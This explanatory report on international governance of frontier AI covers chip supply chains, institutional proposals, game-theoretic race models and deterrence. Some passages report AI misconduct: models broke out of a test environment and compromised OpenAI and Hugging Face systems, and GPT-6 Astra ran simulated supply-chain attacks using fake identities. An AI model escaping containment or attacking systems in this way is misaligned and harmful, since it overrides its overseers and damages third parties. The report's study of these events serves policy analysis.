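# Which Parts of AI Development Need Global Governance, and How Priorities for AGI Could Be Set Internationally

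## What governing AI development involves

AI governance is the mix of laws, standards, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. A government can handle much of this alone, such as deciding whether its police may use face recognition or how its schools treat chatbots. Other matters are harder for one country to settle, because a model trained in one country can serve users in many others, and an accident or crime involving it can hurt people who had no say in its design. States can handle such matters by agreement, but agreements are slow to negotiate and hard to keep, so it matters which parts of AI development need them.

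The international debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. GPT-6 Astra, which the San Francisco company OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI and several outsiders have publicly described most of the steps in its life cycle.

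### One model from chips to incident

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, comes from specialised chips. Nvidia designs the leading ones in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said 100,000 or more of the company's Grace Blackwell processors were used for Astra, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that only a small number of countries host this supply chain. Three of them, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, had already begun using that position to restrict sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking machines to China.

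The chips went into a data centre at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas. The training run there was the company's largest so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The site is subject to American law and draws power from an American grid. Its size also makes it hard to conceal, and Ho and colleagues suggested that oversight of data centres could let outsiders detect large training runs.

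During a training run, a model learns from data for weeks or months. Astra's data included more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to the public summary that OpenAI filed in Europe, and other AI models did a significant part of the supervising. The run produces the model weights, which are the numbers the model has learned, and whoever has them can run or alter the model. A single big run now seems a less natural thing to regulate than it once did. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training, the first pass through the data, falls from 67% of the combined compute of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026. Post-training, the refinement that follows, grows from about 5% to 55% over the same period. If that projection holds, a rule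 that counted only pre-training would miss most of the compute used for training by late 2026.

Governing AI development also involves evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's own tests and outside tests by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Astra ran supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model invented fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. No real system was involved, but a British agency had found a serious fault in a US company's model. Such testing is still largely voluntary. The *International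 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into law.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT subscribers and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon to follow. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian press account, reports this and adds that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability on the company's own scale. OpenAI therefore made the model refuse advanced requests, such as writing working exploits, and planned to loosen these limits for vetted security specialists. Astra entered the European Union market the same day, where the AI Act required the training summary. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,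 said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. OpenAI defines AGI more strictly than most, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks.

Because OpenAI keeps Astra's weights, it can still change its restrictions or withdraw the model. When Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it planned instead to publish the weights by 27 July. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.

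People use AI everywhere, but unevenly. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, with more than half the population in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The two main producers, the United States and China, also use each other's models. Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have adopted Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax in Shanghai. A ban on Chinese models, which the same article treats as a real possibility in Washington, would affect firms like these.

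The last stage is the incident, though one can happen before release. In July 2026, before Astra's release, other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Standart reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, played the main role. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. Rules that begin to apply at release would not have covered this case, because the damage to Hugging Face happened during testing.

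### Who can build frontier models

Very few organisations can build frontier AI models, and most are American. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index. In data running to about the end of 2025, it found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, though it lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. France has Mistral, whose Medium 3 model scored about 135 on the index in May 2025, roughly what an Anthropic model had scored the previous October. OpenAI's best model was near 147 by then.

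Published estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months, largely because they measure different things. Stanford University's AI Index declared the performance gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Then Kimi K3 beat the top Anthropic and OpenAI models in a front-end coding comparison by the evaluator Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the race as reset. But a small gap in scores can still mean a lag of months, and Arena ranks models by which output users prefer, which is a weak guide to how well they do long, difficult work.

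Government tests on harder tasks showed a clearer lag. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. A week after Kimi K3 came out, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published a joint assessment of its cyber skills. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On a set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying, which shows that a model can be dangerous even when it is months behind the frontier.

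Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, as the best of the open-weight group. On general capability, Epoch AI puts the leading open-weight models only four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and suggested that the gap could widen to nine months as Washington tightens access to chips. Release dates may also understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for that reason. Four to nine months is a fair working estimate, with cyber nearer the upper end.

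The lag is small given the resources on each side. American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of Chinese ones, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The lag is small partly because followers learn from leaders, for example through distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If that is right, American policy affects the speed of Chinese AI even without an agreement between the two governments.

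The frontier also keeps moving. Ho and colleagues cited research showing that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Only a handful of companies can build the best model at any given time, but many more will be able to match it a few years later, in countries that have no frontier developer now.

### Levels of governance and kinds of cooperation

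Governance can operate at three levels. At the national level, one state makes rules for its own territory. An American ban on Chinese models, for example, would leave every other country free to use them. A coalition agreement binds a limited group of states and may be open or closed to others. The chip controls of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands are close to this level, although each government enforces its own. The EU's AI Act is hard to classify because 27 states share the law, but to an American developer it looks much like the national law of a very large market. Global governance means rules, standards or bodies meant to cover all states, or at least every state able to build frontier AI.

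The second half of that definition matters because the number of states needed depends on what is being governed. An agreement on training might count as global with only a few signatories, if they included the United States and China, but a rule about misuse would need nearly every state, because the models are already in use nearly everywhere. Ho and colleagues saw a trade-off in starting with a small club of aligned countries. Such a club decides faster, and urgent risks may call for one, but enlisting the remaining countries later can be harder. Which level of governance each issue needs is a separate question that depends on more than whether a harm crosses borders.

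States can also work together more or less closely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines coordination as agreeing on views or goals and then pursuing them separately, and collaboration as doing the work jointly. It uses cooperation for both. Its example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed shared intentions for AI without setting up a joint effort. The British and American test of Kimi K3 is collaboration, because two agencies ran one evaluation together and published one result. Scholars in other fields use these words differently, so a call for "coordination" on AI can mean anything from a joint statement to a shared laboratory.

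### Four models for an international institution

Much of the later discussion of AI institutions uses ideas that Ho and colleagues set out in July 2023. The eleven authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, began with functions that might need to be performed internationally and grouped them into four idealised bodies, each of which has precedents.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Older bodies it imitates |
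|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC); similar panels on biodiversity and ozone |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering |
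| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and spread access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the Global Fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together for joint safety research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; ITER, the international fusion project |

The paper presented this as a starting point. It described its list of functions as non-exhaustive, did not claim that its grouping was the best one, and left open whether existing organisations could take on the work. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023) added that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology, so the precedents can mislead.

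In 2023, research on the risks of advanced AI had far less depth than the climate research available to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessment at the time drew on 14,000 scientific papers and the work of 234 scientists from 66 states. Even so, parts of an international system for building scientific consensus on AI now exist. The *International AI Safety Report* had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, much like the IPCC, which aims to inform policy without prescribing it. The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI.

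Monitoring would be the most contentious function of the proposed Governance Organization. In its mildest form, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter form would follow ICAO, which checks whether national regulators follow good practice. The strictest, modelled on the IAEA's nuclear safeguards, could include inspections of large data centres. The more intrusive the checks, the harder it is to get states to accept them. One way to persuade them comes from aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. States could refuse AI imports on similar grounds. However, standard-setting is slow, and Ho and colleagues doubted that it could keep up with frontier AI.

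To spread the benefits of powerful general-purpose models, the Collaborative would have to share them widely, but the same models can help attackers. Ho and colleagues considered limiting membership to states that accept safety rules, which would make access a reward for joining. Later proposals for countries to build AGI together have the same conflict between sharing benefits and preventing misuse.

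Joint safety research needs access to models that companies guard closely, which complicates agreement on what sounds like the easiest of the four. Researchers can design many tests through an ordinary online connection to a model, but they need its weights to study its inner workings. Ho and colleagues thought that older and less sensitive models might be enough for that. They also worried that a central project would draw safety experts away from the companies where the risky work happens. Pooling money does not guarantee speed either. ITER, one of the two precedents, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private fusion start-ups are on track to overtake it.

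## The case for and against global coordination

The main argument for global coordination is that states competing to build advanced AI may take risks they would all rather avoid, even if none of them is reckless or ignorant. Opponents answer that global rules would take away states' independence and give an advantage to those that cheat. Which argument is stronger depends largely on how bad a disaster would be compared with losing the race, and a simple game-theoretic model makes that comparison exact.

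### A race between two states

Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 100, representing the economic and military gains from advanced AI. Each decides whether to be careful or to hurry, without knowing the other's decision. If both are careful, they split the prize safely. If only one hurries, it wins the whole prize, but there is a 10% chance of disaster. If both hurry, they split the prize, and the chance of disaster is 20%. A disaster destroys the prize and also costs each state D, even if only one hurried.

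If D is 200, a state that hurries alone has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 200, for an average gain of 70. Its careful rival has the same 10% chance of losing 200 but otherwise gains nothing, for an average of −20. If both hurry, each has an 80% chance of gaining 50 and a 20% chance of losing 200, for an average of zero.

| Payoffs at D = 200 (A / B) | B is careful | B hurries |
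|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50 / 50 | −20 / 70 |
| A hurries | 70 / −20 | 0 / 0 |

State A does better by hurrying whatever state B does. If B holds back, A gets 70 by hurrying and 50 by holding back. If B hurries, A gets 0 by hurrying and −20 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both hurry and get 0, although both could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Warning the two governments would not help, because they already know the odds, and neither would promises, because each does better by breaking its own. An agreement therefore needs enforcement. Hurrying gains a state 20, so the expected penalty must be more than 20. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty itself must be more than 40.

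When D, a state's loss in a disaster, is above 400, the state does better by being careful whatever its rival does. Hurrying adds 40 to its expected share of the prize, but it also raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which adds a tenth of D to its expected loss. The gain and the loss are equal at D = 400. At D = 600, for example, a state facing a careful rival gets 50 from care and 30 from hurrying, and a state facing a hurrying rival gets −60 from care and −80 from hurrying. If both states believe D is 600, they don't need inspectors, because neither wants to break the agreement.

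### How much danger the second racer adds

The switch at 400 is neat because the second state to hurry adds exactly as much danger as the first. If it adds less, the two halves of the calculation no longer switch at the same value.

| Chance of disaster if both hurry | Hurrying pays against a careful rival | Hurrying pays against a hurrying rival |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | if D is below 400 | if D is below 400 |
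| 15% | if D is below 400 | if D is below 850 |
| 10% | if D is below 400 | at any D |

If the chance is 15% and D = 600, each state now does best by copying the other, a situation known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Two careful states have no reason to cheat, but a state that expects its rival to hurry will hurry too. With these numbers, a state does better by being careful if it thinks the chance of its rival hurrying is below about 62%. Inspections still help, mainly by reassuring each state that its rival is being careful.

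Several recent papers place the AI race in this middle ground. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work, is a trust dilemma. They say the only reason to race is that ASI might give its owner a decisive military advantage. But that prospect would also give rivals a strong motive to attack before the project finishes, and losing control of the ASI would be among the worst possible outcomes. Spying does not remove the problem, because the leader gains little by racing if rivals can steal the research, and rivals have more reason to use force if they cannot.

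*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be to make mutual restraint stable, assuming neither side gains anything if both hold back. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough. If disaster is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a gap in ability between the two states and uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. For evenly matched states and a winner-takes-all prize, racing is the only stable outcome in their model when the cost of catastrophe is below about 1.6 times the value of winning. Mutual restraint is the only stable outcome above about 8.9 times, and between these thresholds the outcome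 depends on trust. If the states are less sure what ASI requires, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2 times. In another case, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the algebra is simple enough for readers to check.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier result, which corresponds to the last row of the table. Tan models a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will deploy. Since a disaster would ruin both sides whoever caused it, the expected loss reduces the payoffs from deploying and waiting equally, and so doesn't affect the choice between them. A bigger disaster therefore deters neither side and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of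 conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

These results conflict less than they seem. If each hurried project carries an independent 10% risk of disaster and both run to the end, the combined risk is 19%, close to the first row. If the race ends when the first project finishes, only that project's risk counts, which gives the last row. Tan assumes that the second mover gets almost nothing. Chinese models are four to nine months behind American ones and still advancing, so it seems doubtful that the race would stop at the first success unless the winning system were powerful enough to disable its rivals.

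Tan also proposes two remedies: liability for unsafe deployment, and a rule that makes the winner share the prize. In the two-state game with D = 200, requiring a lone winner to hand over a quarter of the prize makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Against a careful rival, care yields 50 and hurrying yields 47.5. Against a rival that hurries, care yields 2.5 and hurrying yields nothing. The rule's weakness is enforcement, because a state that has just won a decisive advantage may refuse to share.

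Both sides' arguments therefore depend on whether anyone can win such an advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They cut mutual racing to 1 because of the risks of war and loss of control. They then cut racing alone to 3 because rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. Racing against a restrained rival then gains nothing, but racing is still better than holding back if the rival races. The result depends on a one-point difference between numbers that they treat as a rough ranking.

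They also argued in July 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little and many frontier models were open-weight. Private spending has since become enormous. In February 2026 the White House's science adviser said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year.

### When the states disagree about the danger

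All this assumes that both states put the same value on D. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of racing outweigh the advantage of being first. In the model, both countries have the same information and perceptions, but real governments may differ in both.

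In the original game, if A believes that D is 200 and B believes it is 600, A hurries and B, the more frightened state, is careful, so A takes the prize. By their own estimates, A gets 70 and B gets −60. B would do no better by hurrying too, because its payoff would fall to −80.

B could try to change A's mind. Research that both governments trust would help, and such research matters more when they disagree than when they already agree. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. It adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes such disagreements harder to settle.

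B could also compensate A for not hurrying. A gains only 20 by hurrying, while B loses 110, so compensation worth anything between those amounts would leave both better off. It need not be money. In the model behind *The IAEA Solution*, a lagging state gives up one dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer, because each side keeps getting something it would lose by cheating. In practice, though, a state hoping for compensation has a reason to understate its worries.

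Some disagreement is about values, which experiments can't settle. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall two attitudes to catastrophic risk from the nuclear age. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" treated defeat as worse than annihilation.

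Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the choice to build an ASI depends on how much worse a government considers extinction than domination by a rival. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of an ASI that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It will build if it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, but will probably hold back if it regards extinction as several times worse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that the distinction between defeat and extinction can also favour racing, because losing a race is less frightening if defeat is survivable, especially when the chance of destruction is low.

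### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model

The two-state game gives each side only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead lets competitors choose how much safety to give up. Most later models build on it.

Each of *n* teams has a level of ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

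A high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners, so risk falls as μ rises. Risk also falls when there is less enmity between teams and, usually, when there are fewer teams. Armstrong and colleagues got a more surprising result when they compared teams that know nobody's ability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 2.

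| Teams and enmity | Nobody's ability known | Own ability known | Everyone's ability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team can tell when cutting corners would help it win. A team that knows nothing about anyone's ability weighs a small gain in its chance of winning against a sure loss of safety, and with two teams and μ = 2 it chooses full safety. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety. When everyone's ability is public, the leader cuts safety just enough that overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up, so a narrow lead means low safety.

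In the third row, however, where enmity is low, full knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge. Using a similar model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to take risks when they learn they are close. Inspections that show both sides are keeping an agreement can also show them how close they are, so it may be wiser to let inspectors confirm compliance without revealing how capable each side's models are.

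The model's scale allows for disasters worse than defeat, because only the ratios matter. If winning is worth 100, losing 0 and disaster −400, then *e* is 0.2, as in the third row. Making disaster worse has the same effect as reducing enmity. Other assumptions are less realistic. The model ends when one team wins and ignores any AI that the losers go on to build, a gap that Roussel and colleagues also list in their own work. Followers do keep building, and each new system brings its own chance of an accident.

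The teams also choose their precautions once, whereas real developers adjust as they go. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in shows that a leading developer sometimes slows down, though two weeks is short compared with a lead of several months. Finally, the model leaves out how hostile the laggard is to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a lagging state that waits to deploy a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, provided that the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard's capabilities are weak. The model of competing teams is most useful for showing which changes raise or lower the danger, and its percentages are not forecasts.

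### The American objection

The United States government is the most important opponent of global AI governance. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

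Kratsios gave his reasons at a summit in New Delhi the following February, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that international efforts are either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination. In his view, a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also argued that safety controls make it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He compared AI with nuclear power, arguing that fear had held back nuclear power's benefits for decades.

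Kratsios opposed global rules but called for national rules on matters such as child protection and intellectual property, and for rules tailored to each sector. As an alternative to global rules, he offered American technology that other countries could own and run within their borders, with American loans and volunteers to help them adopt it.

Much of this is persuasive where the effects of AI stay within one country. Countries differ over what children should see online, and a world body has no obvious advantage in deciding that. The argument is weaker where one country's choices endanger another. In the two-state game, the careful state loses 20 because its rival hurries, and it can reduce that risk only by influencing the rival, not through domestic law. A treaty limits a state's freedom, but it also gives the state a say in what its rivals do, and signing one is a sovereign act.

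The point about established companies has some force too, because large firms can afford compliance staff and small ones often can't. Rules that covered only frontier developers would avoid most of that cost, since few companies can build frontier models. American practice is also more flexible than the speeches suggest. Five months after the New Delhi speech, the United States and Britain jointly tested Kimi K3. The United States accepted close cooperation with one ally while rejecting a global regime, so coalition agreements remain possible.

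### One institution or many

Global rules need not come from one global body. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares regimes in which a single institution has authority over an issue with regimes in which authority is divided among many. Its evidence comes from trade, the environment and other fields, so it shows how institutions tend to behave but does not prove how an AI institution would behave.

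Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. At that pace, an AI treaty could arrive several generations of models too late. Cihon and colleagues expect AI agreements to be especially hard to negotiate, because states have unequal stakes in AI and companies know more about it than governments do.

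A central body can also concentrate risk. If states put all their issues in one institution, its failure damages work on all of them, and a company that wants to influence the rules has only one office to lobby. Supporters of centralization usually reply that better design can reduce these risks, through rules that expire unless members renew them, regular renegotiation, and separate parts that members can replace one at a time. Lobbying is also a problem when governance is split among many bodies, because powerful actors can afford to send people to every meeting and small ones cannot.

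Supporters of scattered governance also value experimentation. Several institutions can try different rules, learn from the results and copy what works, whereas a single set of global rules might lock in an early mistake. Cihon and colleagues take this argument seriously, but note that consolidation can be slow. Trade agreements took decades to merge into the World Trade Organization. In the meantime, separate bodies can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged a switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and only a later amendment resolved the conflict with climate policy.

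A single body would also address Kratsios's worry about developing countries by giving them one place to go. Attending many overlapping forums is expensive, especially for poorer states. When there are several forums, strong states can choose the one where they expect to win. Developed countries moved intellectual property from one UN body to another and then into the World Trade Organization, despite developing countries' protests. Weaker parties sometimes benefit from changing forums too, as campaigners did when they left a stalled forum and obtained the treaty banning landmines.

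Any institution also has to choose between broad membership and demanding rules. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues suggest that agreements among a critical mass of states, with separate treaties for separate problems, might avoid this trade-off. They conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than having none. For AI, this favours starting with narrow agreements that states can combine later, unless a danger is so near that there is no time to combine them.

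### Concentrated power and cheating

Opponents also fear that a body strong enough to control AI would be strong enough to abuse it. Some oppose controls on AI chips for the same reason, warning that they could lead to one-world government. Katzke and Futerman reply that racing concentrates power too. The few people in charge of a winning project would have an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreign states, which would make a coup easier. A secret crash programme would also leave courts and legislatures little time to set limits. Both fears are reasonable. The danger would be greatest if states put all their work into one joint project, while an inspection body that never holds model weights would have much less power to abuse.

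A more practical objection is that an agreement favours whoever breaks it. After the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, replied that a one-sided pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The writer noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan in September 2025 to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that even a mutual pause would work, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret if neither could check compliance.

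The working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) extends the point to agreements that rely on reputation. Cooperation can last when anyone who cheats has to deal with the same partners again, but only if the parties are patient, expect the relationship to continue and can see what the others do. Dasdan argues that AI does not meet these conditions, and that it is harder to control than nuclear weapons because the same systems have both civilian and military uses. A state that expects a decisive victory also has little reason to care about future dealings.

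Whether the objection holds depends on which game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma it is right, and an agreement without enforcement harms the state that keeps it. In a trust dilemma, a state that is confident its rival will comply gains nothing by cheating, and when D is above 400 in the original game, it would lose by cheating. No serious proposal for a mutual pause asks one side to stop alone, so the think tank's point is about whether states can detect cheating. If they can detect it early enough to resume their own work, a state gains much less by cheating.

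### Deterrence instead of agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can restrain one another without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI, so they have strong reason to stop it. Rivals could begin by spying, then tamper with training data or quietly degrade a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling systems. As a last resort, they could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this is already the default situation between major powers, and that governments only have to recognise it.

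In the two-state game, sabotage supplies the missing penalty for hurrying. At D = 200, hurrying alone is worth 70 and care is worth 50. If a sabotaged state gets nothing, a 29% chance of sabotage is enough to make care the better choice. Deterrence also roughly handles disagreement between states about the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attack if any rival finds a project's risk unacceptable, so the most frightened state able to attack nearly has a veto.

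The obvious drawback is war, which this calculation leaves out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if developers become very good at stopping hackers and spies, missiles may be the only threat left. One government might then strike a data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous model was training there. They add that deterrence works only if every important government already believes in it, and that better algorithms and distributed training would gradually make big data centres less necessary. Sabotage could therefore delay dangerous AI but probably not prevent it. Developers might try to avoid attack by burying a data centre, but Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that this could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction.

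They also accept that deterrence has to be maintained. States would have to make clear how they would respond to particular acts, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals observe those centres well enough to avoid false alarms. They cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and suggest similar understandings not to fortify data centres. Deterrence can therefore replace a global institution more easily than it can replace agreement between rivals.

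In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a more modest alternative. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and build defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. The great attraction of this strategy is that a state can pursue it without anyone else's consent. The defences would help most against a hostile rival, and much less against the kind of disaster D stands for, which affects every state regardless of who causes it.

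## How to decide which issues need international rules

States that accept the case for cooperation still have to choose what to cooperate on, because diplomats and technical experts are scarce and time spent negotiating a minor issue may be needed for a serious one. *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Maas, 2024) divides AI problems into those that a national or local government could handle, those that would benefit from international coordination, and those that may require it, such as the most extreme risks of advanced systems. Deciding which category a problem belongs in is the hard part.

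In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a test based on four factors that give states a reason to handle an issue by international agreement: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability. They applied the test to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international action in five.

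### The four factors

A cross-border externality is a cost or benefit that one country's conduct imposes on people in another. If a model with weak safeguards helps a criminal attack a hospital abroad, little of the harm falls on the developer's own country, so its government has too little reason to insist on better safeguards. Benefits can also cross borders. When UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in simulations, users in Brazil gained from a test that British taxpayers had paid for. A government that counts only its own citizens' gains will fund fewer such tests than would be best for the world. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives two reasons for the growth of global AI initiatives: these externalities and the fact that AI development itself runs through several countries.

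Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the country with the weakest rules. It can make a good national law ineffective, and fear of it can stop a government from passing one. The risk depends on how much a rule costs to obey and how easily the activity can move.

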